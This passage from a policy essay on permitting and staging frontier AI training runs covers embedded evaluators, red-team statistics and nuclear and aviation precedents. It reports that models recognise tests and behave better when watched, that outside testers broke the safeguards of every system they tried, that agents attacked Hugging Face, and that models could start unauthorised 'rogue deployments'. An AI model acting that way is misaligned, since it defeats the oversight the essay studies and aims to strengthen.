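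OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR's task is the closest to what a gate at the start of reinforcement learning would need. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records.

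Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a permitting body should not count it as independent evaluation.

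OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

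Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. The rule should keep errors and gossip out of published reports. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI also learns which questions its staff have been answering.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that better access would still not be enough, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

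Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which would deal with revocable access. It would not address friendships, and strict rules on them would exclude many of the few people who can do the work. The best available compromise is probably to publish such ties, as METR does, and to pair METR's staff with testers from another field.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is of little use if they are afraid to speak. OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 raises this wider issue. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

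ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak reported being told that the reason was the manner of communicating with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety before its near-term interests.

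The public evidence does not show who is right. A developer must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, including those who leak them to a friendly evaluator. But colleagues who do not know which messages broke the rules will probably tell evaluators less, and the researchers say they fear this has already happened.

A permit could remove much of the uncertainty by stating that anything an employee tells an accredited evaluator in confidence counts as authorised, with a short list of exceptions, such as passwords. It could also require the developer to notify the permitting body before dismissing anyone who had dealt with the evaluators in the past year, so that the body could interview that person first. Under such a rule, an outsider would have heard both sides of the October dispute before the dismissals took effect, although the rule would not have decided the dispute.

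### How much testing is enough

Suppose testers plant harmful actions and the monitor catches every one. If its true chance of missing an action is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing such a clean record is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so:

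p ≈ 3/n

If testers find no misses in 300 trials, they can state with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a miss. At ten minutes each, those would take one person about three years of full-time work, so only automated tests can support such a claim. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 1,000 failures a week for a model that takes 10 million actions in that time.

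If testers see a single miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 470 trials to support a claim of "below 1 percent". They should fix the number of trials beforehand so that they can't keep testing until the figures look good.

The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of what will happen in use, but attackers do not choose their requests at random. Suppose one request in a million gets past a filter. Then 30,000 random requests have a 3 percent chance of including one that does, but an attacker who finds one can keep using it and share it. Attackers also learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent.

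In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

Many hours of failed attacks can mislead in the same way. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype filter for dangerous requests. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 people failed to find one approach that worked on all ten test questions. That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it. In February 2025, 339 people attacked the revised version in a public test lasting about a week. Four got through all eight levels, one with a single general approach. Because the two versions differed, the second result doesn't contradict the first, but the first was a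 poor guide to the filter that people would use.

For claims about attackers, the team is a better unit for the calculation. If ten independent teams each spend 40 hours and all fail, the upper bound on the chance that another team like them would succeed in 40 hours is about 26 percent. That is much weaker evidence of safety than 400 hours without success suggests. The specification should therefore state the number of teams, their skills, access and computing budget, and how long each will have. The report should give the time to the first success as well as the percentage of attempts that worked.

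### What outside testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. That is a real improvement, but a determined group could easily spend that long.

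AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and found two new security flaws. By combining them with another weakness, an attacker could have taken over the agent's computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports.

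That September, CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

Both institutes supported a public competition whose results appeared in 2026. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. The results are useful for comparing models, since the success rate ranged from 8.5 percent against the least resistant model to 0.5 percent against the most resistant, but even the lowest rate is about one success in every 200 attempts.

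Some tests measure what a model can do rather than whether its safeguards hold. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed them all, though the network had no active defenders. A test with only two or three attempts could easily have missed this capability.

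METR has looked at developers' controls as well as their models. In 2026 it studied OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and placed a red-teamer inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a model runs for its own purposes without permission. METR published the study in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It had warned of roughly this kind of incident, but no outside body had the power to act on the warning.

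### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A fictional company with an odd name, or a temptation that seems too convenient, can be enough to trigger it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability. The 3/n rule then bounds only the failure rate during tests, and the rate in ordinary work may be far higher.

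Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model in September 2025, reports that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activations associated with this suspicion, misbehaviour rose in some tests, which suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. The model may have recognised more than 13 percent of the tests, because it need not mention everything it notices.

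By February 2026, a model's apparent awareness of being tested had stopped an outside assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research received early versions of the model in late January and saw no egregious misbehaviour, but that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without lengthy new experiments, and gave no formal assessment. A permitting body must not treat the lack of a formal assessment as a pass.

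The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, similarly found that reliable testing before deployment "has become harder to conduct", partly because models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Testers can respond by building tests from records of real work, examining activations for signs that the model suspects a test, and separately reporting results from transcripts where it mentions one. The best option is to study what the model did when nobody was testing it. Two of Apollo's four claims, on training and internal use, concern this kind of evidence, which is a strong argument for embedding evaluators. But a model could suspect that it is being watched outside tests too, and real work may include few chances to do serious harm.

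### After a finding

Testers should report serious findings to the developer and the permitting body at the same time. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but all of these people are inside the organisation Transluce is assessing. Under a permit, testers would need to be able to contact the body that controls the compute directly.

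A finding that refutes a claim should void the safety case, as a failed alarm or an unapproved connection does in the worked example.

The original testers should retest the repair, because they know how they found the fault. A second team should look for related faults, since a repair can easily block one attack but not similar ones. The repaired system also needs new trials, because the 300 clean results for the old monitor are evidence about the new one only where the developer can show that nothing relevant has changed.

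Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. During a training run, this could happen within a week, so testers should note which results depend on a particular checkpoint. For example, findings about the model's honesty will expire sooner than findings about the building's locks.

### Whether there are enough testers

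Belfield estimates that a scheme would cover at most 20 frontier runs a year. In a lean design, a team of six would spend eight weeks on each run. That is 48 person-weeks a run, or 960 a year for 20 runs, which would require about 22 full-time people working 44 weeks each.

Apollo's team of six will spend about 17 weeks at OpenAI on a single subject, covert subversion. A fuller design would need similar teams for biological misuse, for hacking, and for theft and containment. The four teams would take about 408 person-weeks per run, or roughly 185 full-time people for 20 runs. If five developers were training at once, the four teams at each would occupy 120 people.

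Nobody keeps a register of qualified testers. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and the specialist non-profits and companies seem to have at most a few dozen each. A reasonable guess seems to be 200 to 400 qualified testers worldwide. Many of them have other duties or ties to a developer that would rule them out, so perhaps 50 to 200 could work on a scheme like this. The lean design is therefore feasible now, but the fuller one might need nearly everyone available. Audits required by state laws will need the same people.

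A shortage of skilled testers is probably a bigger constraint than money. If Anthropic and Accenture together spend $2 billion over five years, they could pay for about 800 people at $500,000 each a year, including equipment and computing. But the work takes years to learn, and developers compete for the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation with separate specialities, which would help a permitting body recruit from computer security and biology without expecting every tester to know every field.

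Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Making access to compute and training data conditional on the findings would give them influence, but it would not supply more evaluators. Until there are more, a permitting body would do better to cover fewer training runs thoroughly than to approve all of them after two weeks' work.

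## Granting permission in stages: the nuclear precedent

A permitting body that has read a safety case and a red team's report can approve the first part of a training run, look at what the training produced, and then decide on the next part, instead of approving or refusing the whole run at once. Nuclear regulators have long worked this way, because a builder can correct a flawed foundation fairly cheaply before the reactor is built on top of it but can hardly correct it afterwards.

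### The British site licence

Nobody in Britain may install or operate a nuclear reactor without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Every licence carries the same 36 standard conditions, which fill about 20 small pages of ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). They contain few technical rules. Most require the operator to make "adequate arrangements" for things such as training or maintenance. ONR can then insist on approving those arrangements and any later change to them.

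Condition 14 requires a process for writing and assessing safety cases at every phase, from design to decommissioning. Condition 23 requires a safety case for each operation that may affect safety. The case must identify the limits within which the operation is safe, and these limits become operating rules that staff must follow at all times.

Condition 27 bans operating any plant unless its safety mechanisms are connected and working. Under a similar condition for AI, Anthropic would have breached its licence by leaving its bioweapon filters off for contractors for 11 months. Under condition 31, ONR can order the operator to shut down any plant or process, and the operator may not restart it without ONR's consent.

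### Where the work stops

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) defines a hold point as a point in a project that the operator may not pass until ONR releases it. Conditions 19 to 22 allow hold points during construction, design changes, commissioning, and modifications or experiments on existing plant. The operator divides the work into stages where appropriate and justifies the safety of its proposals. ONR then specifies which stages need its consent.

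For a new reactor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) gives these as typical hold points:

- pouring the first concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety;
- commissioning, including the arrival of nuclear fuel on the site;
- starting operation, for instance first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction;
- later changes to the design or operation that could affect safety.

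ONR requires its permission before the first concrete is poured, when there is still no radioactive material on the site, to keep design options open. Once the operator has built something, it can argue that a safer design would cost too much to be reasonable. An AI developer that has spent a billion dollars on pretraining could make the same argument for finishing the model, which is another reason for a light gate before pretraining starts.

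ONR has two ways to impose a hold. It can use the powers written into the licence conditions, and an operator that ignores them commits an offence. For less hazardous work, it can use powers granted in the operator's own procedures, and release the hold by letter, email or meeting minutes. These powers have no statutory force, but ONR can use the licence conditions if the operator doesn't comply.

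An AI permitting body could copy this division. It would give formal consent for each tranche of compute and handle most changes to a run by email. For example, a new batch of mathematics problems would need only a note in the log, but a new tool that lets the model send messages outside the sandbox would need formal consent.

ONR usually advises operators to allow three months for a decision. Its inspectors meet the operator beforehand to agree on the scope of the request and the evidence for it. But they normally do not comment on drafts of the safety case until the operator's own committees have finished with it, because they would then have to judge a document they had helped to write.

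### How much risk is acceptable

British operators must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means adopting a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable") treats this mainly as a matter of reasoned argument, supported by calculations. Gross disproportion has no legal definition. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of Britain's health and safety regulator, suggested that operators should spend about twice the value of the benefit when the risk to the public is low, and about ten times when it is higher.

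Suppose a safety measure would reduce the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people by 1 in 100,000, for the 60-year life of a reactor. If preventing one death is worth an assumed £2 million, the benefit is:

0.00001 × 60 × 100 × £2 million = £120,000

With a factor of ten, the operator should spend up to £1.2 million on the measure. If the accident would also cost £50 billion to clean up, the benefit rises by £30 million before the factor is applied, so the result depends heavily on which harms the operator counts.

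ONR does not consider whether an operator can afford a measure, and it holds small and large companies to the same standard. It also takes the view that it has no authority to weigh national concerns such as "keeping the lights on". AI developers will argue that a delay helps a rival country. Under the British approach, ministers would weigh that argument, and inspectors would judge only whether the next step is safe.

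ONR's inspectors also have numerical targets. Each has a basic safety level, which a new plant should at least meet, and a much stricter basic safety objective, beyond which inspectors need not press for improvements. The Office for Nuclear Regulation sets nine, including these:

| Risk | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly radiation dose to someone off the site in normal operation | 1 millisievert, which is also a legal limit | 0.02 millisieverts |
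| Yearly chance that an accident kills a particular person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

An operator that meets a target still has a duty to reduce the risk further. ONR also warns inspectors against arguments over small refinements to a calculation, because moving an estimate just past a target "does not make an unsafe situation safe". An operator also may not justify a period of higher risk solely on the grounds that it will be short. That rule would suit AI training well, since a developer will be tempted to defend each extra week of a run by saying it is only a week.

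### Fuel loading at Vogtle

American regulators rely more on a fixed list. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a combined licence to build and operate Vogtle Unit 3, a reactor in Georgia. The licence came with a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria. The operator could not load fuel until the NRC had found that the reactor met all the criteria.

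By the summer of 2022 only two criteria remained, according to World Nuclear News' *First new Vogtle unit closing in on October fuel load*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made its finding on 3 August, and its *NRC Authorizes Vogtle Unit 3 Fuel Loading and Operation* (2022) reports that this was the first reactor to reach this point under a combined licence. The operator had done most of the tests itself. The NRC's official notice (2022) explains that NRC staff relied mainly on the operator's notifications and on their own inspections of the related work.

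Control over fuel is the closest precedent for making access to compute conditional, because a reactor cannot run without it. At Vogtle, however, the operator already had fuel in storage, so the NRC was controlling its use. ONR can intervene earlier. Under condition 4, it can require an operator to get its consent before first bringing nuclear material for a new installation onto the site.

The British rule is therefore a model for suppliers who have yet to deliver chips, and the American rule for developers who already own them. The American rule would be harder to enforce for chips than it is for fuel. Loading a reactor takes days of heavy work, and the NRC's permanent on-site inspectors would notice. A developer can start a training run with a few commands, so the permitting body would need a meter on the data centre or someone inside it to detect one.

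A fixed list gives the builder certainty. According to Georgia Power's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022), once the NRC had made its finding, the operator needed no further findings to load fuel or start the reactor. But this left no formal hold point between loading the fuel and running at full power, where ONR would typically have set one. NRC inspectors kept monitoring the plant, and the agency could still have ordered a shutdown.

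A fixed list would also work for the sandbox, the shutdown system and the protection of an AI model's weights, but the permitting body would still have to judge the model's abilities at each hold point, much as ONR judges each new stage of a reactor.

### What staging costs

A company that wants to build a new type of reactor in Britain can first ask for a generic design assessment, in which regulators examine the design before anyone chooses a site. The full assessment has three steps, each more detailed than the last. The assessment of the French EPR design ran from 2007 to 2012, and the assessment of the Chinese HPR1000 ran from 2017 to 2022. A successful result is generally valid for ten years, so several power stations can share the cost.

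Regulators' fees are a small part of that cost. In 2015, the US Government Accountability Office reported that developing a new reactor design and getting it certified could cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including $50 million to $75 million in NRC fees. The applicant spends most of the money on design work and evidence, some of which it would need anyway.

The nuclear regulators are large. ONR has roughly 700 staff for about three dozen licensed sites, and the NRC has had close to 3,000 in recent years. A regulator covering 20 frontier runs a year could be much smaller, but even the smallest version would need inspectors, lawyers and computer security specialists as well as the 22 or so testers estimated earlier.

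In 2025, a taskforce commissioned by the British government and led by the economist John Fingleton concluded that all this had become excessive. *e-mc2.gr's UK ‘most expensive place’ to build nuclear power, review finds* quotes the taskforce's criticism of a fragmented system that produced "conservative and costly decisions not proportionate to the actual risk being managed". The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) also blamed indecisive government departments and an industry that had little reason to challenge costly demands because it faced so little competition.

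In *NIA response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce final report*, the Nuclear Industry Association welcomed the taskforce's 47 recommendations, as expected of a body representing companies that pay for regulation. A coalition of 25 civil society groups had already warned of the dangers of cutting safety rules and said that the taskforce's interim proposals lacked "credibility and rigour". The government sided with the taskforce and, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, is putting one lead regulator in charge of each nuclear project and expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027.

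The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has accepted part of the criticism. Its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, wrote in April 2026 that ONR could become "even more efficient". Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, renames the basic safety objective the "regulatory focus level" without changing the numbers for accidents. It tells inspectors not to treat this level as a target or seek improvements below it.

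The taskforce's findings are good evidence that British nuclear regulation costs too much, but weaker evidence against hold points. Its best-known example, about £700 million spent on protecting fish at the Hinkley Point C power station, comes from environmental rules. Unlike the nuclear industry, frontier AI developers compete fiercely and will challenge delays, so an AI permitting body is more likely to face too much pressure from industry than too little.

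### When the regulator depends on the industry

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and cut off nearly all its electricity. The operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the disaster was "man-made" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the power company, TEPCO.

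The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as Britain's offshore inspectors, before Piper Alpha, had worked for the department that promoted oil. According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power, but the agency did not make TEPCO prepare for one. Years earlier, regulators had told power companies that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, then asked the companies to write a report justifying that decision.

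A company that wants approval will often supply the reasons for it. At Fukushima, the regulators had already decided before they asked for those reasons. They also depended on the companies for technical knowledge. An AI regulator would find that dependence hard to avoid, because so few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model.

Charging the industry for regulation seems to be a smaller danger. ONR recovers its licensing costs from applicants under powers set by law, so a company cannot pay less because it dislikes a decision. An AI permitting body should have the same power to charge, employ its own testers, and sit outside any department that promotes AI. The existing government institutes do not meet that last condition. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the department for science and technology, its American counterpart is part of the Department of Commerce,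 and both departments promote their national AI industries.

### A training run in three tranches

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on a million chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Together, the chips perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so the run takes:

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The permitting body releases the compute in tranches of 10, 30 and 60 percent. For simplicity, we assume that pretraining uses the first two tranches, reinforcement learning uses the third, and the chips run at the same speed throughout.

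| When the body decides | What it releases | Evidence it needs | It refuses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 10%: 10²⁶ FLOP, 2.9 days | An outside break-in test of the data centre; a timed shutdown drill; the developer's forecast of test scores at both hold points | Testers can copy out a dummy file of weights, or the shutdown is too slow |
| First hold point, after 10% | 30%: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 8.7 days | Scores of the first checkpoint set against the forecast; the meter's record of compute used | A dangerous ability is above the forecast range |
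| Second hold point, after 40%, when pretraining ends | 60%: 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 17.4 days | Tests of the pretrained model for weapons knowledge and hacking; an attack on the sandbox in which it will learn to act; trials of the monitoring; a review of the tasks that will earn reward | Testers find a way out of the sandbox, or the monitor misses more planted actions than the case allows |

The later tranches can be larger because a model's progress depends more on the factor by which its compute grows than on the absolute amount added. The second tranche multiplies the total by four, and the third by only two and a half. If the developer's previous model took about 10²⁶ FLOP, testers can compare the new model at the first hold point with one they already know well.

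Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually make the adjustments to the model smaller and smaller, which improves its performance. A checkpoint from the first three days has not had these smaller adjustments, so its scores would make it look less capable than a finished model of the same size. Before testing, testers should train a copy of the checkpoint further with the same gradually shrinking adjustments, and the permit should include the compute for that.

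The third tranche is the riskiest, because the model then starts to act on computers, and 17 days is a long time to go without a decision. The daily tests from the earlier worked example would help, and a cautious permitting body could split the tranche in two.

If each hold lasts five days and every chip sits idle, at an assumed $2 an hour, the two holds cost:

1,000,000 chips × 240 hours × $2 = $480 million

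The run costs about $1.4 billion at the same price, so the holds would add about a third. But developers could use the chips for other work during the holds, such as answering customers' requests or running smaller experiments. If that work occupied 90 percent of the chips, the loss would fall to $48 million. The release would still slip by ten days, which may matter more to the developer than the money.

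ONR's usual three months would be impossible here, because a single 90-day hold with every chip idle would cost $4.3 billion, three times the cost of the run. The testers therefore have to do most of their work, including the attack on the sandbox, before the first chip starts, which leaves five days to test the new checkpoint and read the results. That is very little time to investigate results that don't match the forecast, so the permitting body must be free to extend a hold when this happens.

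### Where the analogy breaks down

Engineers can predict a reactor's behaviour from well-tested physics, and they have records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. They combine the two in a probabilistic safety analysis (PSA), which traces the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely each chain is. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, part of the safety report for the EPR reactor in Britain, compares the reactor's results with the targets of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). No AI developer can do the same with any confidence, because nobody has failure rates for a model's honesty or a complete list of the ways it could cause harm.

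Testing can't fill the gap, because by the 3/n rule a regulator would need about 300,000 training runs without a catastrophe to show that the chance per run was below 1 in 100,000. At 20 runs a year, that would take 15,000 years. A government could still set such a figure as its acceptable level of risk, but a permitting body could not use it as a pass-or-fail test for developers.

Nuclear risk estimates deserve some scepticism too. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in every 4,000 reactor-years, far more often than designers calculate for modern reactors. The comparison is not quite fair, because most reactors are older than those designs, but the commission's account of Fukushima shows how people can leave a known hazard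 out of the analysis.

The biggest difference is that a model may acquire a dangerous ability between two hold points, whereas a reactor's fuel does not acquire unforeseen properties as the power rises. Tests at the 10 percent hold might reveal nothing about that ability. Smaller tranches reduce this problem but do not remove it, since the testers may not think to look for the ability.

Training is easier to stage than a reactor in one respect. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and that heat destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. A paused training run needs no cooling, and the developer can store the checkpoint for months and then resume from it. The permitting body can therefore safely stop a run on suspicion alone, as long as nobody can steal the stored weights.

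ONR's draft principles say that where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, inspectors may concentrate mainly on the hazard: how bad the outcome could be and what is in place to prevent it. Under the same approach at an AI hold point, testers would assume that the model has any dangerous ability they cannot rule out, and check whether the sandbox, the monitoring and the shutdown system would contain it. If so, the developer would get its next tranche, even though nobody could put a number on the risk.

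## Deciding how much the applicant may check itself: the aviation precedent

Every hold point requires more findings, for example, that the alarms work, the logs are complete, and the sandbox still has no way out. A permitting body with a few dozen technical staff cannot make them all, and many of the people best able to do so work for the developer. Aviation regulators have the same problem and address it through delegated certification, which lets the applicant's own staff make findings on the regulator's behalf.

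### How an airliner gets its certificate

In the United States, the manufacturer of a new airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves the design. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Type certification goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA decides which published standards the design must meet.
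2. The two agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each standard, for instance by calculation or flight test. They settle disputes and unusual features in documents called issue papers.
3. The manufacturer runs the tests and submits the results.
4. For each standard, the FAA or somebody acting for it makes a finding that the design complies.
5. The FAA issues the certificate.

Some standards are very specific. Everyone on board must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half of the exits, for example. For failures of the aircraft's systems, regulators instead set a maximum probability that depends on how bad the result would be:

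| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, possibly a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

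The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure. Regulators wanted system failures to cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours, and assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause one:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

No manufacturer can test for that directly, because by the 3/n rule the test would need three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both give one in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. A single sensor would exceed the limit by a factor of 10,000. According to Sofema Aviation Services' (2024) summary of the European guidance, designers must also assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely, and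 make sure that its failure alone would not be catastrophic.

### Compliance is not a safety case

Most of this process is a check against standards, not a safety case in the strict sense. The manufacturer shows that it has met several hundred requirements, and the regulator infers from this that the aircraft is safe. The analyses of system failures come closest to a safety case, but nobody has to submit an overall argument that the aircraft is acceptably safe.

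Inferring that a system is safe because it meets the standards is reasonable when the standards cover nearly everything that can go wrong, and aviation has had decades of accidents to base them on. The inference is weaker for new and complex systems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, warns that meeting every applicable standard "does not necessarily ensure safety" once systems interact in ways nobody foresaw.

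Delegation is riskier in AI because the field has few agreed standards. An engineer at an aircraft company has little room to favour the employer when checking an evacuation time against a 90-second limit. Judging whether a model is probably honest leaves an AI company's engineer a great deal of room to do so, and the engineer may not notice it happening. A permitting body should therefore start with much less delegation than the FAA allows, and delegate more as standards appear.

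### Delegation at Boeing

American law lets the FAA delegate findings to qualified private people. Boeing has an Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit of its own employees acts for the FAA. In 2019 the unit had about 1,500 people, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and covered five aircraft families.

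The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate to the applicant. For the 737 MAX, it first delegated about 40 percent of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's account of what the FAA did and did not know largely matches the international review's.

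### How the 737 MAX outgrew its hazard assessment

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly and relied on one sensor. An earlier version on a military tanker had used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

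Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move:

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

If the pilots did nothing, the stabiliser would have stopped after about two seconds under the original limit but could keep moving for about nine under the new one, so the pilots' reaction time mattered much more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the assumed four-second reaction time. That guidance was meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

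Boeing's safety assessment put one MCAS failure in the hazardous class, with its limit of 1 in 10 million. To meet the limit, it multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. The system itself could then fail as often as:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, or once in 10,000 hours

The international reviewers did not consider this a standard use of the guidance. A design that a single faulty sensor could defeat would not have been acceptable in the catastrophic class, so the choice of class mattered more than any later calculation. The reviewers also found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed.

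### What the regulator did not learn

In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They checked the plan with a colleague whom Boeing had authorised to act for the FAA, who agreed to it. This is the clearest evidence in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report that delegation itself failed, because the person meant to represent the regulator approved a way to avoid its scrutiny.

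On the morning that managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of the first to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the second, which needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft that March.

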